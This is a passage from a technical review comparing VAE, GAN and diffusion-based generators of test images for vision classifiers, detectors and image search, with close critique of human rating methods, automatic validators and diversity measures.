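$$z_j = F_j(z_{j-1}) + \gamma\, G_j(z_{j-1} + c)$$

Here *F*<sub>j</sub> is a layer of the diffusion model, *G*<sub>j</sub> is a trainable copy of it, and *c* is a signal computed from the classifier's prediction. The strength γ starts at zero, so the first image is the one the diffusion model would have produced on its own.

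ControlNet learns from a large set of images, each paired with the guidance that should produce it. Nobody has such a set for errors that nobody has found yet, so HyNeA tunes the added network afresh for every test. Suppose that the diffusion model has drawn a tiger shark and the tester wants the classifier to call it a hammerhead. HyNeA calculates

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert - \ln p_{\text{hammerhead}}(x)$$

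where *x* is the current image, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting image and *p* is the classifier's probability for the wrong class. The left-hand term penalises changes to the pixels. The other term falls from 3.9 to 0.7 as the probability of "hammerhead" rises from 2% to 50%. HyNeA then works backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps to find how each weight in the added network affects the loss. It adjusts the weights, draws the image again and repeats.

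This is much like Dunn and colleagues' feature perturbation, which also follows gradients to make small changes to a generator's internal activations. Because that method works inside a GAN, it would have been a natural one to compare with HyNeA.

### The comparison

Weissl and colleagues call Mimicry's method latent recombination because it blends two StyleGAN codes, and GIFTbench's method latent perturbation because it adds noise to a latent vector. They ran only the Stable Diffusion version of GIFTbench, reasoning that diffusion gives better images. They also replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's loss. The team includes developers of both Mimicry and GIFTbench, so they presumably knew how to run them well.

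The comparison covered three tasks. On ImageNet, the tools tested standard classifiers on ten classes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, they tested a network that detects attributes such as glasses or a smile. On road scenes, they tested YOLOv8, which detects objects such as cars. The road task did not include Mimicry. The table gives the average resources used per test.

| Task | Tool | Seconds | Images shown to the network under test |
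|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HyNeA | 94 | 25 |
| | Mimicry | 109 | 2,498 |
| | GIFTbench | 206 | 700 |
| Faces | HyNeA | 221 | 30 |
| | Mimicry | 52 | 2,673 |
| | GIFTbench | 1,217 | 1,796 |
| Road scenes | HyNeA | 113 | 6 |
| | GIFTbench | 175 | 232 |

HyNeA needs very few images but takes much longer on each one. On ImageNet, the figures work out to 3.7 seconds per image for HyNeA, 0.29 for GIFTbench and 0.04 for Mimicry. HyNeA's small advantage over Mimicry in total time on ImageNet means little, because HyNeA's times had a standard deviation of 99 seconds.

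### Failures and labels on ImageNet

HyNeA and GIFTbench changed the classifier's label in every ImageNet test, and Mimicry did so in 82%. HyNeA's final label was always one of the two classes that the classifier had originally ranked highest. More than 80% of GIFTbench's tests and about half of Mimicry's ended in some other class, which Weissl and colleagues count as poor control. Control matters to a developer who wants to know whether a network confuses two particular kinds of shark. But GIFTbench doesn't aim for a particular class, and a clear picture of a pizza that the classifier labels a teddy bear is still a usable test.

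The human ratings are more informative. Two groups, with 11 and 9 valid responses, judged whether each image still showed its original class and how realistic it looked.

| | Label kept | Realism (0 to 1) | Unsure about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA (diffusion) | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench (diffusion) | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry (StyleGAN) | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

The published averages, spreads and effect sizes are consistent with a sample of 40 images per tool, with "unsure" counted as half. If so, 31 of HyNeA's images clearly kept their labels, compared with 17 of GIFTbench's and 10 of Mimicry's. HyNeA's lead over each rival is statistically significant on both label preservation and realism.

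The raters agreed with one another only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of classes may be one reason, since the ten include three sharks, two rays, a cock and a hen, and many people can't tell a tiger shark from a great white. GIFTbench also did worse than in the 2024 benchmark, where the same kind of search with Stable Diffusion kept the label in 53% of teddy-bear failures and 86% of pizza failures at the high step.

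HyNeA's images had the highest structural similarity to their starting images on all three tasks. This is expected because its loss penalises pixel changes and it can adjust any part of a picture. Mimicry had the same penalty but could only blend whole codes. HyNeA's images were also the most diverse, except on road scenes, where GIFTbench led. Diversity was measured by how widely the images spread in another network's feature space. Because HyNeA changes its images so little, much of that variety must come from the starting images.

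A tool that follows gradients and keeps pixel changes small may also find the same weaknesses as the pixel attacks that Weissl and colleagues want to improve on. Running HyNeA's tests on classifiers trained to resist pixel changes would show whether the tests reveal anything new. Dunn and colleagues ran their own tests on such classifiers.

### Faces and road scenes

HyNeA also reached a 100% failure rate on the other two tasks, but these results are weaker evidence because the human study covered only ImageNet. On faces, the expected label comes from the network under test. If the network detects glasses on a generated face, HyNeA alters the image to make the network stop detecting them. If the alteration removes the glasses, the network's new output is correct, yet the image still counts as a failure. Weissl and colleagues describe HyNeA as making attributes appear or disappear. Similarly,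 a detector should stop reporting a car that has faded from the road.

Mimicry did badly on faces because it needs a second image from a target class to blend with the first, and it had no reliable way to obtain a face with a particular attribute, such as a goatee. This is a limitation of Mimicry rather than of GANs, since Detect, which follows gradients as HyNeA does, used StyleGAN to make tests for glasses.

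### Diffusion, pretraining or gradients?

HyNeA and GIFTbench used the same Stable Diffusion model and prompts for the road scenes, so these scenes give the cleanest evidence about the search. HyNeA changed all of the detections that counted, and GIFTbench changed about 72%. The detector's confidence in the relevant class fell by 0.95 with HyNeA and 0.83 with GIFTbench. GIFTbench mostly degraded the whole picture until the detector stopped working, according to Weissl and colleagues, so using a diffusion model does not guarantee good tests.

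On ImageNet, the effect of the diffusion model is harder to isolate. GIFTbench and Mimicry both work without gradients, so the gap between them gives a rough estimate of what diffusion adds. GIFTbench leads Mimicry by 17 points in label preservation, about a third of HyNeA's 50-point lead over Mimicry. GIFTbench had 17 clear successes and Mimicry had 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16 by Fisher's exact test). The two tools also search differently, which may account for some of the gap.

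The remaining 33 points separate two diffusion tools. Gradients and the penalty on pixel changes probably account for some of them, but HyNeA also had a newer generator, REPA-E, which trains its autoencoder and diffusion model together. *DiffusionBench* (2026) trained the same kind of diffusion model on the latent codes of many different autoencoders. REPA-E versions came close to the top in image quality and the older Stable Diffusion autoencoder did worse, so a model's age matters even among diffusion models.

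Stable Diffusion's earlier training on captioned pictures can't explain HyNeA's lead on ImageNet, because only GIFTbench used Stable Diffusion there. That training may still have helped GIFTbench against Mimicry. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) provides evidence that diffusion has an advantage even without outside pictures. It trained a VAE, a diffusion model and two related models on the same images and gave all four the class label. The VAE's pictures were the blurriest, and neither pretraining nor conditioning can explain the blur. However, the study didn't include a GAN or search for classifier errors.

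Gradients make generating tests with diffusion models faster. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry's search would take about 1,150 seconds per ImageNet test if it ran on a diffusion model, 12 times as long as HyNeA takes. However, the owners of commercial systems often don't give testers the access needed to compute gradients.

### Altered photographs and image search

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, August 2026) also compares GANs with diffusion models, but for testing image search. The researchers tested Amazon's commercial Titan and the public OpenCLIP, two networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar pictures. They applied dozens of image-altering techniques, from rotation to diffusion, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 30,000 ImageNet images and about 20,000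 images from an industrial partner.

For each technique, they mixed the altered images with the originals and searched the collection. A result from the wrong category counted as a failure. They had LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about pictures, score each image's realism from 0 to 18. They also measured how far each altered image had moved from its original in the network's number space, where 0 means no change. The average shift doesn't measure how much the altered images differ from one another.

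The table averages their results over the tools in each group, except for the overall score, which is their own.

| | GAN group | Diffusion group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the odds of failure | **−32%** | −37% |
| Realism, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | **8.4** |
| Realism, ImageNet | 9.0 | **10.1** |
| Realism, industrial images | 8.4 | **9.3** |
| Shift from the original, ImageNet with OpenCLIP | 0.302 | **0.317** |
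| Overall score | 0.655 | **0.684** |

The odds fall in both groups because the searches of unaltered images returned only half as many pictures, so only the order is meaningful. The overall score weights failures and realism at 40% each and consistency at 20%. Diffusion ranked first of ten categories and GANs fifth. Simple changes to colour, contrast and weather, which use no generative model, came a very close second at 0.682.

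Besides DCGAN and CycleGAN, the GAN group includes neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture and isn't a GAN. Style transfer caused the most failures in the group. Without it, the group's figure would be −39%, slightly behind diffusion. CycleGAN, which converts pictures from one visual style to another, scored 12.0 for realism on the industrial images, the same as the best diffusion tool.

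Several of the diffusion tools used pretrained text-to-image models. SaSPA, which De Silva and colleagues rank among the best techniques overall, also guides its model with the outlines of the original photograph and automatically discards poor results. A GAN tool could use such a filter too. The study therefore compares old GANs with newer, better-equipped diffusion tools. It includes no StyleGAN or VAE.

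The realism gaps of one to two points are also small, given that rewording the instructions to LLaVA shifted its scores by an average of 2.8 points. Nobody checked whether the altered images still belonged to their original categories, and De Silva and colleagues say the failure figures for strong changes are upper bounds. Most of the tools edit an existing photograph instead of searching a latent space for an error, so the study is only indirect evidence about test generators. The study suggests that diffusion produces more realistic images than older GANs, but not that it finds more errors or produces more varied images.

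### Whether VAEs and GANs are outdated

A plain VAE is now hard to justify as a test generator for detailed photographs. The case against GANs is weaker, since the only GAN tool compared with HyNeA doesn't use gradients and deliberately blends two classes. For simple images, neither 2026 comparison changes the findings of the 2024 benchmark, in which Stable Diffusion gave the fewest usable MNIST tests at the high step and took far longer. Many practical classifiers still take small, plain images as input, although Weissl and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that digits are too simple for evaluating modern systems.

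The newest tools still use autoencoders. HyNeA's diffusion models work in the latent space of an autoencoder, and Duan and colleagues published LATTE, which uses a VQ-VAE, five months after HyNeA. They describe the focus of their work as their method of searching the latent space rather than the generator.

Newer GANs and VAEs can also be much better than the ones testers have tried. *CADMA* (November 2026) measures how much of the real variety in a dataset each generator covers. On ImageNet, diffusion models average 0.708 and GANs 0.527, but the recent GANs StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN did better than BigGAN, which most of the ImageNet testing studies used. In the paper's table of nine generators for a set of face photographs, a deep VAE from 2022 comes first, just ahead of a latent diffusion model, and StyleGAN-XL comes seventh. Coverage limits which errors a generator can expose, but it doesn't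 measure how good the images are as tests.

A fairer test of GANs would compare feature perturbation or Detect on StyleGAN-XL with HyNeA, using the same classifiers and the same limit on computing time, and would have people check the labels.

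## How human ratings and automatic scores change the ranking

A tool can lead on one score and fall far behind on another for the same images. Riccio and Tonella's 2023 study shows this by having both people and automatic checkers, including DAIV, assess the same images. Each cell below gives SINVAD's figure first and feature perturbation's second. The bottom row is an estimate from the published percentages.

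| Score | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepts the image | 97% / 90% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| People find it valid, leaving out disputed images | 100% / 99% | 90% / 81% | 60% / 100% |
| People find it valid, out of all images | 96% / 93% | 67% / 61% | 30% / 100% |
| Valid and label kept, out of all images | 56% / 50% | 6% / 28% | 25% / 100% |

On SVHN, SINVAD with its VAE matches or beats the other tool when labels are ignored, but falls far behind when they are counted. On ImageNet, DAIV's scores don't separate the two tools, although people could make sense of far fewer of SINVAD's images.

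### What each study asked people

| Study | Raters per image | Possible answers | If raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 crowd workers | One class, or none | Dropped the image |
| Maryam and colleagues | 2 crowd workers | One class, or none | Counted it as not valid |
| Weißl and colleagues (Mimicry) | About 20 crowd workers | Every class they could see, or none | Averaged the answers |
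| Merabishvili and colleagues (truncation) | 2 assessors | Yes or no to a named class | Discussed it until they agreed |
| Weissl and colleagues (HyNeA) | 9 or 11 people | Yes, no or unsure to a named class, plus a realism score | Averaged the answers |

Choosing from a list is a demanding test of a label, because the rater doesn't know which class the tester hopes to see. But the options on the list affect which images count as valid. For CIFAR-10, Maryam and colleagues offered the ten classes and "not a real-world object", so a worker who saw a clear picture of a chair had no correct option. For ImageNet they added "another real-world object", which presumably counted as valid. That may partly explain why 74% to 100% of the benchmark's ImageNet failures were valid, but only 31% to 62% of its CIFAR-10 failures, since the generators probably didn't produce large photographs that much better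 than small ones.

Merabishvili and colleagues named the class in their question, which probably makes people more generous about labels. Somebody who has to choose a digit for an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 will choose 9 about half the time. Asked whether the image is a valid example of a 9, the same person may say yes, and might have said yes to a 4 as well. The wording could also have the opposite effect, since people may readily label an ugly image a 9 but not consider it a "valid example". A "no" could mean that the image shows another digit or no digit at all, so the study can't separate validity from label preservation.

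The assessors in the truncation study did not know which setting had produced an image or how the classifier had labelled it, so they couldn't favour one setting. They saw only images that had passed an automatic screening for similarity to the starting image, whereas the benchmark's workers rated images that had not been screened this way. An 80% acceptance rate is easier to reach with screening than without it.

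Weißl and colleagues let raters tick several classes per image, which suits a tool that aims for the border between two classes. This should raise validity, because ticking any class counts as valid. It also means that a rater who is unsure between 5 and 6 can tick both and so keep the original label. Weißl and colleagues add the scores for the original and target classes to find how often people saw either one. A rater who ticked both would count twice in that sum unless each tick carried half the weight.

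In the HyNeA study, people rated realism from 1 to 5 and separately said whether the named object was present. Weissl and colleagues say a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test, even if everybody can identify the object. Riccio and Tonella would call the same picture valid, so a generator that draws recognisable but artificial-looking pizzas would do well in their 2023 study and badly on HyNeA's realism score.

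### Many answers about a few images

The number of raters can make a study look larger than it is. In Mimicry's evaluation, about 20 people rated each dataset, but they saw only ten images from each tool. The 18-point gap in validity between Mimicry and SINVAD on MNIST therefore amounts to about two images. If 20 people all reject the same two images, their 40 rejections still give evidence about only two images. Mimicry's lead is more believable than this suggests because it was similar on four datasets, each with its own images and raters.

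HyNeA's results appear to be based on even fewer. Each person saw ten images from HyNeA and ten from Mimicry, but only two from GIFTbench, because it supported only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear. The study used two sets of images and received 20 usable responses in all, which gives 40 answers about four GIFTbench images. The published averages and spreads for HyNeA and Mimicry are also consistent with 40 answers each, so Weissl and colleagues probably compared all three tools on pizza and teddy bear alone.

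If so, HyNeA's large lead in label preservation is based on four images per tool. Significance tests that treat the 40 answers as 40 separate images greatly overstate the certainty of that lead. The raters were fairly consistent about which images they preferred, but another four images might have given a different result.

A larger set of images can be impractical to rate in full. In the evaluation of *DiffGAN* (2024), a tool that looks for images on which two classifiers disagree, experts judged a sample against set criteria. The researchers then used bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew new samples at random from the rated images, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the validity rate each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the rate is. For SINVAD on ImageNet, where people agreed that six of 20 images were valid, 95% of such redraws would give a rate between 10% and 50%.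 The DiffGAN researchers also multiplied the rate by the average number of images per run to estimate how many valid images each tool makes, which is more useful for comparing tools than the rate alone.

### When two raters disagree

Riccio and Tonella's percentages leave out disputed images, while the benchmark's count them as not valid.

SINVAD's ImageNet validity rate ranges from 30% to 60% depending on how disputed images are counted. The workers agreed that six images were valid and four were not, and they disagreed about the other ten. The published figure of 60% leaves out the disputed images and is based on six of ten. Dividing by all 20 images, as the benchmark does, gives 30%. Averaging all the answers, as in the Mimicry study, would count each disputed image as half valid and give 55%.

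A simple model shows the general pattern. Suppose that each worker has the same probability *p* of recognising any of a tool's images, and that two workers judge independently. Both accept an image with probability *p*² and both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)², so the three methods give

$$\text{disputed images dropped: } \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} \qquad \text{all images: } p^2 \qquad \text{answers averaged: } p$$

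| Chance that a worker recognises an image | Disputed images dropped | All images | Answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 36% | 60% |

The same tool can score 94%, 64% or 80%, depending on how disputed images are counted. The gap between two good tools also changes. A tool at 0.9 leads one at 0.8 by about five points if disputed images are left out, and by 17 if they count as invalid. Real workers disagree less often than the model predicts, because some images are obvious to everyone, but the counting methods still differ in the same direction.

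This explains part of the disagreement over SINVAD's SVHN images, 90% of which were valid in the 2023 study and 67% in Mimicry's. Averaging the 2023 answers would give 80%, so 10 of the 23 percentage points between the studies come from how the answers were combined.

Dropping disputed images could reverse a ranking within the benchmark. On SVHN at the high step, 26 of the VAE's 66 failures were valid (39%), as were 30 of the GAN's 83 (36%). If the workers agreed on 75% of the VAE's images and 68% of the GAN's, leaving out the disputed ones would bring both shares to about 53%, and a slightly wider gap in agreement would put the GAN ahead. Agreement on SVHN in the 2023 study did vary this much, from 68% to 76% depending on the tool. A study can avoid the problem by reporting how many of each tool's images were valid, invalid and disputed.

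### Checking images with a VAE

Automatic checkers, or validators, are meant to save people this work. Riccio and Tonella tried two, DAIV and SelfOracle, which both rely on a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. A VAE reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image doesn't belong to the task.

The two differ in how they set the limit. DAIV needs a second dataset of images that don't belong, such as Fashion-MNIST for a digit classifier, and uses the limit that best separates the two datasets. It also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty about each pixel. SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester chooses what share of genuine images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella allowed 0.01%, which would be about six of MNIST's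 60,000 training images.

On average, the checkers agreed with people on 78% of the images. People accepted 88% of the images on average, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

The automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, did especially badly on images from the generators compared here, SINVAD and feature perturbation. People rejected 26 of these images, not counting disputed ones, but both checkers accepted all 26. Most of the bad images they caught came from DeepJanus, which redraws house numbers in black and white. These redrawn images look nothing like SVHN photographs, and both checkers also rejected 46 that people could read.

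On ImageNet, both checkers accepted all 80 images from the four tools, including those that people rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns edges, colours and textures from which it can rebuild almost anything, even a meaningless patchwork. The VAE could also rebuild the celebrity portraits in DAIV's second dataset fairly well, so no limit separated them cleanly from ImageNet.

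On MNIST, by contrast, people agreed on 99 DLFuzz digits and could read all of them, but DAIV rejected 59. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise to it. SelfOracle accepted all 99, so the choice of checker alone could move DLFuzz from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.

A checker that measures how closely an image resembles the training set favours generators trained on the same data, because VAEs and GANs learn to produce images that resemble it. A high score for one of them is therefore weak evidence that its images make sense.

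It is less clear whether the checkers also favour VAEs over GANs. DAIV accepted 97 of SINVAD's MNIST images and 90 of feature perturbation's, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 by Fisher's exact test), and the other datasets showed almost no difference. But there is good reason to suspect a bias, because a blurred image has little fine detail for a second VAE to lose and so should be easy to rebuild. Toledo and colleagues' VAE-based similarity score showed signs of this on Fashion-MNIST. A simple test would be to run a checker on real photographs and on their VAE reconstructions, and see whether the reconstructions score better, which would mean that the checker favours blur.

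Neither checker uses the expected label, so both pass a 5 that has turned into a clean 1. Maryam and colleagues gave this as a reason for relying on people in the benchmark.

### Newer ways to automate the check

In more recent work, people judge only the difficult images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, one of which is a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier learns from hand-labelled examples which combinations of scores indicate an acceptable alteration. It then labels the remaining images, but keeps only the labels it is confident about. A person labels a few of the others, the classifier retrains, and the process repeats until every image is labelled.

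This method, HiL-TV, classified 97% of the images correctly on average. With the same amount of hand labelling, combining several measures improved accuracy by an average of 15% over the VAE error alone, and getting human input during the process added another 7.5%.

The method still takes a good deal of human work. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs*, Ghobari's 2024 thesis on an earlier version, reports that reaching 96% accuracy required people to label 20% of a set of power-grid photographs and 50% of a set of altered CIFAR-10 images. Reaching 98% required them to label 40% and 70%, respectively. If the accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, the method was right about only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images it labelled on its own when overall accuracy was 96%.

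HiL-TV compares an image with its original, so it could catch some label changes that DAIV and SelfOracle miss. However, the researchers tested it on existing photographs altered with simulated weather and in other ways, not on images from a latent search. An image can also be close to its original and still have the wrong label, which is a weakness of Duan and colleagues' semantic drift score too. A checker trained on one generator's images might misjudge another's, so a fair comparison of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models would need hand-labelled examples from all three.

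Weissl and colleagues suggest using FID in place of human realism ratings. Across nine settings of HyNeA's learning rate, which controls how strongly it changes the image, FID ranked the results much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But a high learning rate visibly damages the images, so almost any quality score should get worse as the damage increases. The result supports using FID to tune HyNeA, but it doesn't show that FID would rank a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model as people would. FID also scores a whole set of images, so it can't identify individual bad ones.

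### What counts as a different test

The studies disagree even more about diversity than about validity, and Riccio and Tonella and Maryam and colleagues didn't measure it at all.

| Study | What it measures | Which images count |
|---|---|---|
| Merabishvili and colleagues | Average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between pairs of images | Those that people accepted |
| Weissl and colleagues | Spread of the images in another network's feature space | All generated tests |
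| Weißl and colleagues | How evenly the images cover the possible target labels | All generated images |
| Duan and colleagues | Distinct wrong labels per seed, and distinct pairs of conflicting labels from two classifiers | All failures |

LPIPS and feature spread measure appearance, while the other scores measure variety in the classifier's answers. Counting confusion pairs, or pairs of conflicting labels, gives slightly more detail than counting wrong labels. If one classifier reads a 4 and the other reads a 9, that is one pair. A ten-class task has 90 possible pairs when it matters which classifier gave which label.

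The ranking can change with the measure. People recognised more of Mimicry's MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images than SINVAD's, but SINVAD appears to have covered the possible labels more evenly on both datasets. Weißl and colleagues tested only whether Mimicry's coverage was better, and the p-values of 0.986 and 0.998 strongly suggest it was worse. Mimicry's coverage was clearly better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

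High coverage can be a sign of poor control, so Weißl and colleagues also report an "escape ratio", the share of images for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two predictions. On ImageNet it was 59% for SINVAD and 7% for Mimicry. The ratio is based on the classifier's predictions, so it can't show what people would see in the images.

The number of tests also affects these scores. If a classifier's errors were spread evenly over nine wrong labels, *n* tests would be expected to reveal

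$$9\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n\right)$$

of them, which is about four for five tests and eight for 20. A tool with more failures will therefore seem more diverse even if its errors are no more varied. Duan and colleagues dealt with this for confusion pairs by also comparing equal numbers of failures. An average distance has the opposite weakness, because two very different images can score higher than 40 moderately different ones.

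All these measures should cover only usable tests, because unusable tests can look very diverse. Suppose ten failures start from 9s, and the classifier labels six of them 4 and the other four 0, 3, 5 and 7. That looks like five kinds of error. If people find that the last four images do show a 0, a 3, a 5 and a 7, the classifier was right about them, and only one kind of error remains. Invalid images distort appearance scores in the same way. This may explain why GIFTbench led in diversity on HyNeA's road scenes, where GIFTbench mostly degraded the picture.

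Merabishvili and colleagues limited their diversity score to images that people had accepted, but they compared only settings of one GAN. None of these studies ranks VAEs, GANs and diffusion models by the diversity of their accepted images. The group's scores also depend on few images. Without truncation, people accepted 11 MNIST images, so one unusual image affects 10 of the 55 pairs, or 18%. At ψ = 0.6, people accepted 20, and one image affects 10% of the pairs. Repeatedly drawing the same number of usable tests from each generator would make the averages comparable and show how much they depend on individual images.
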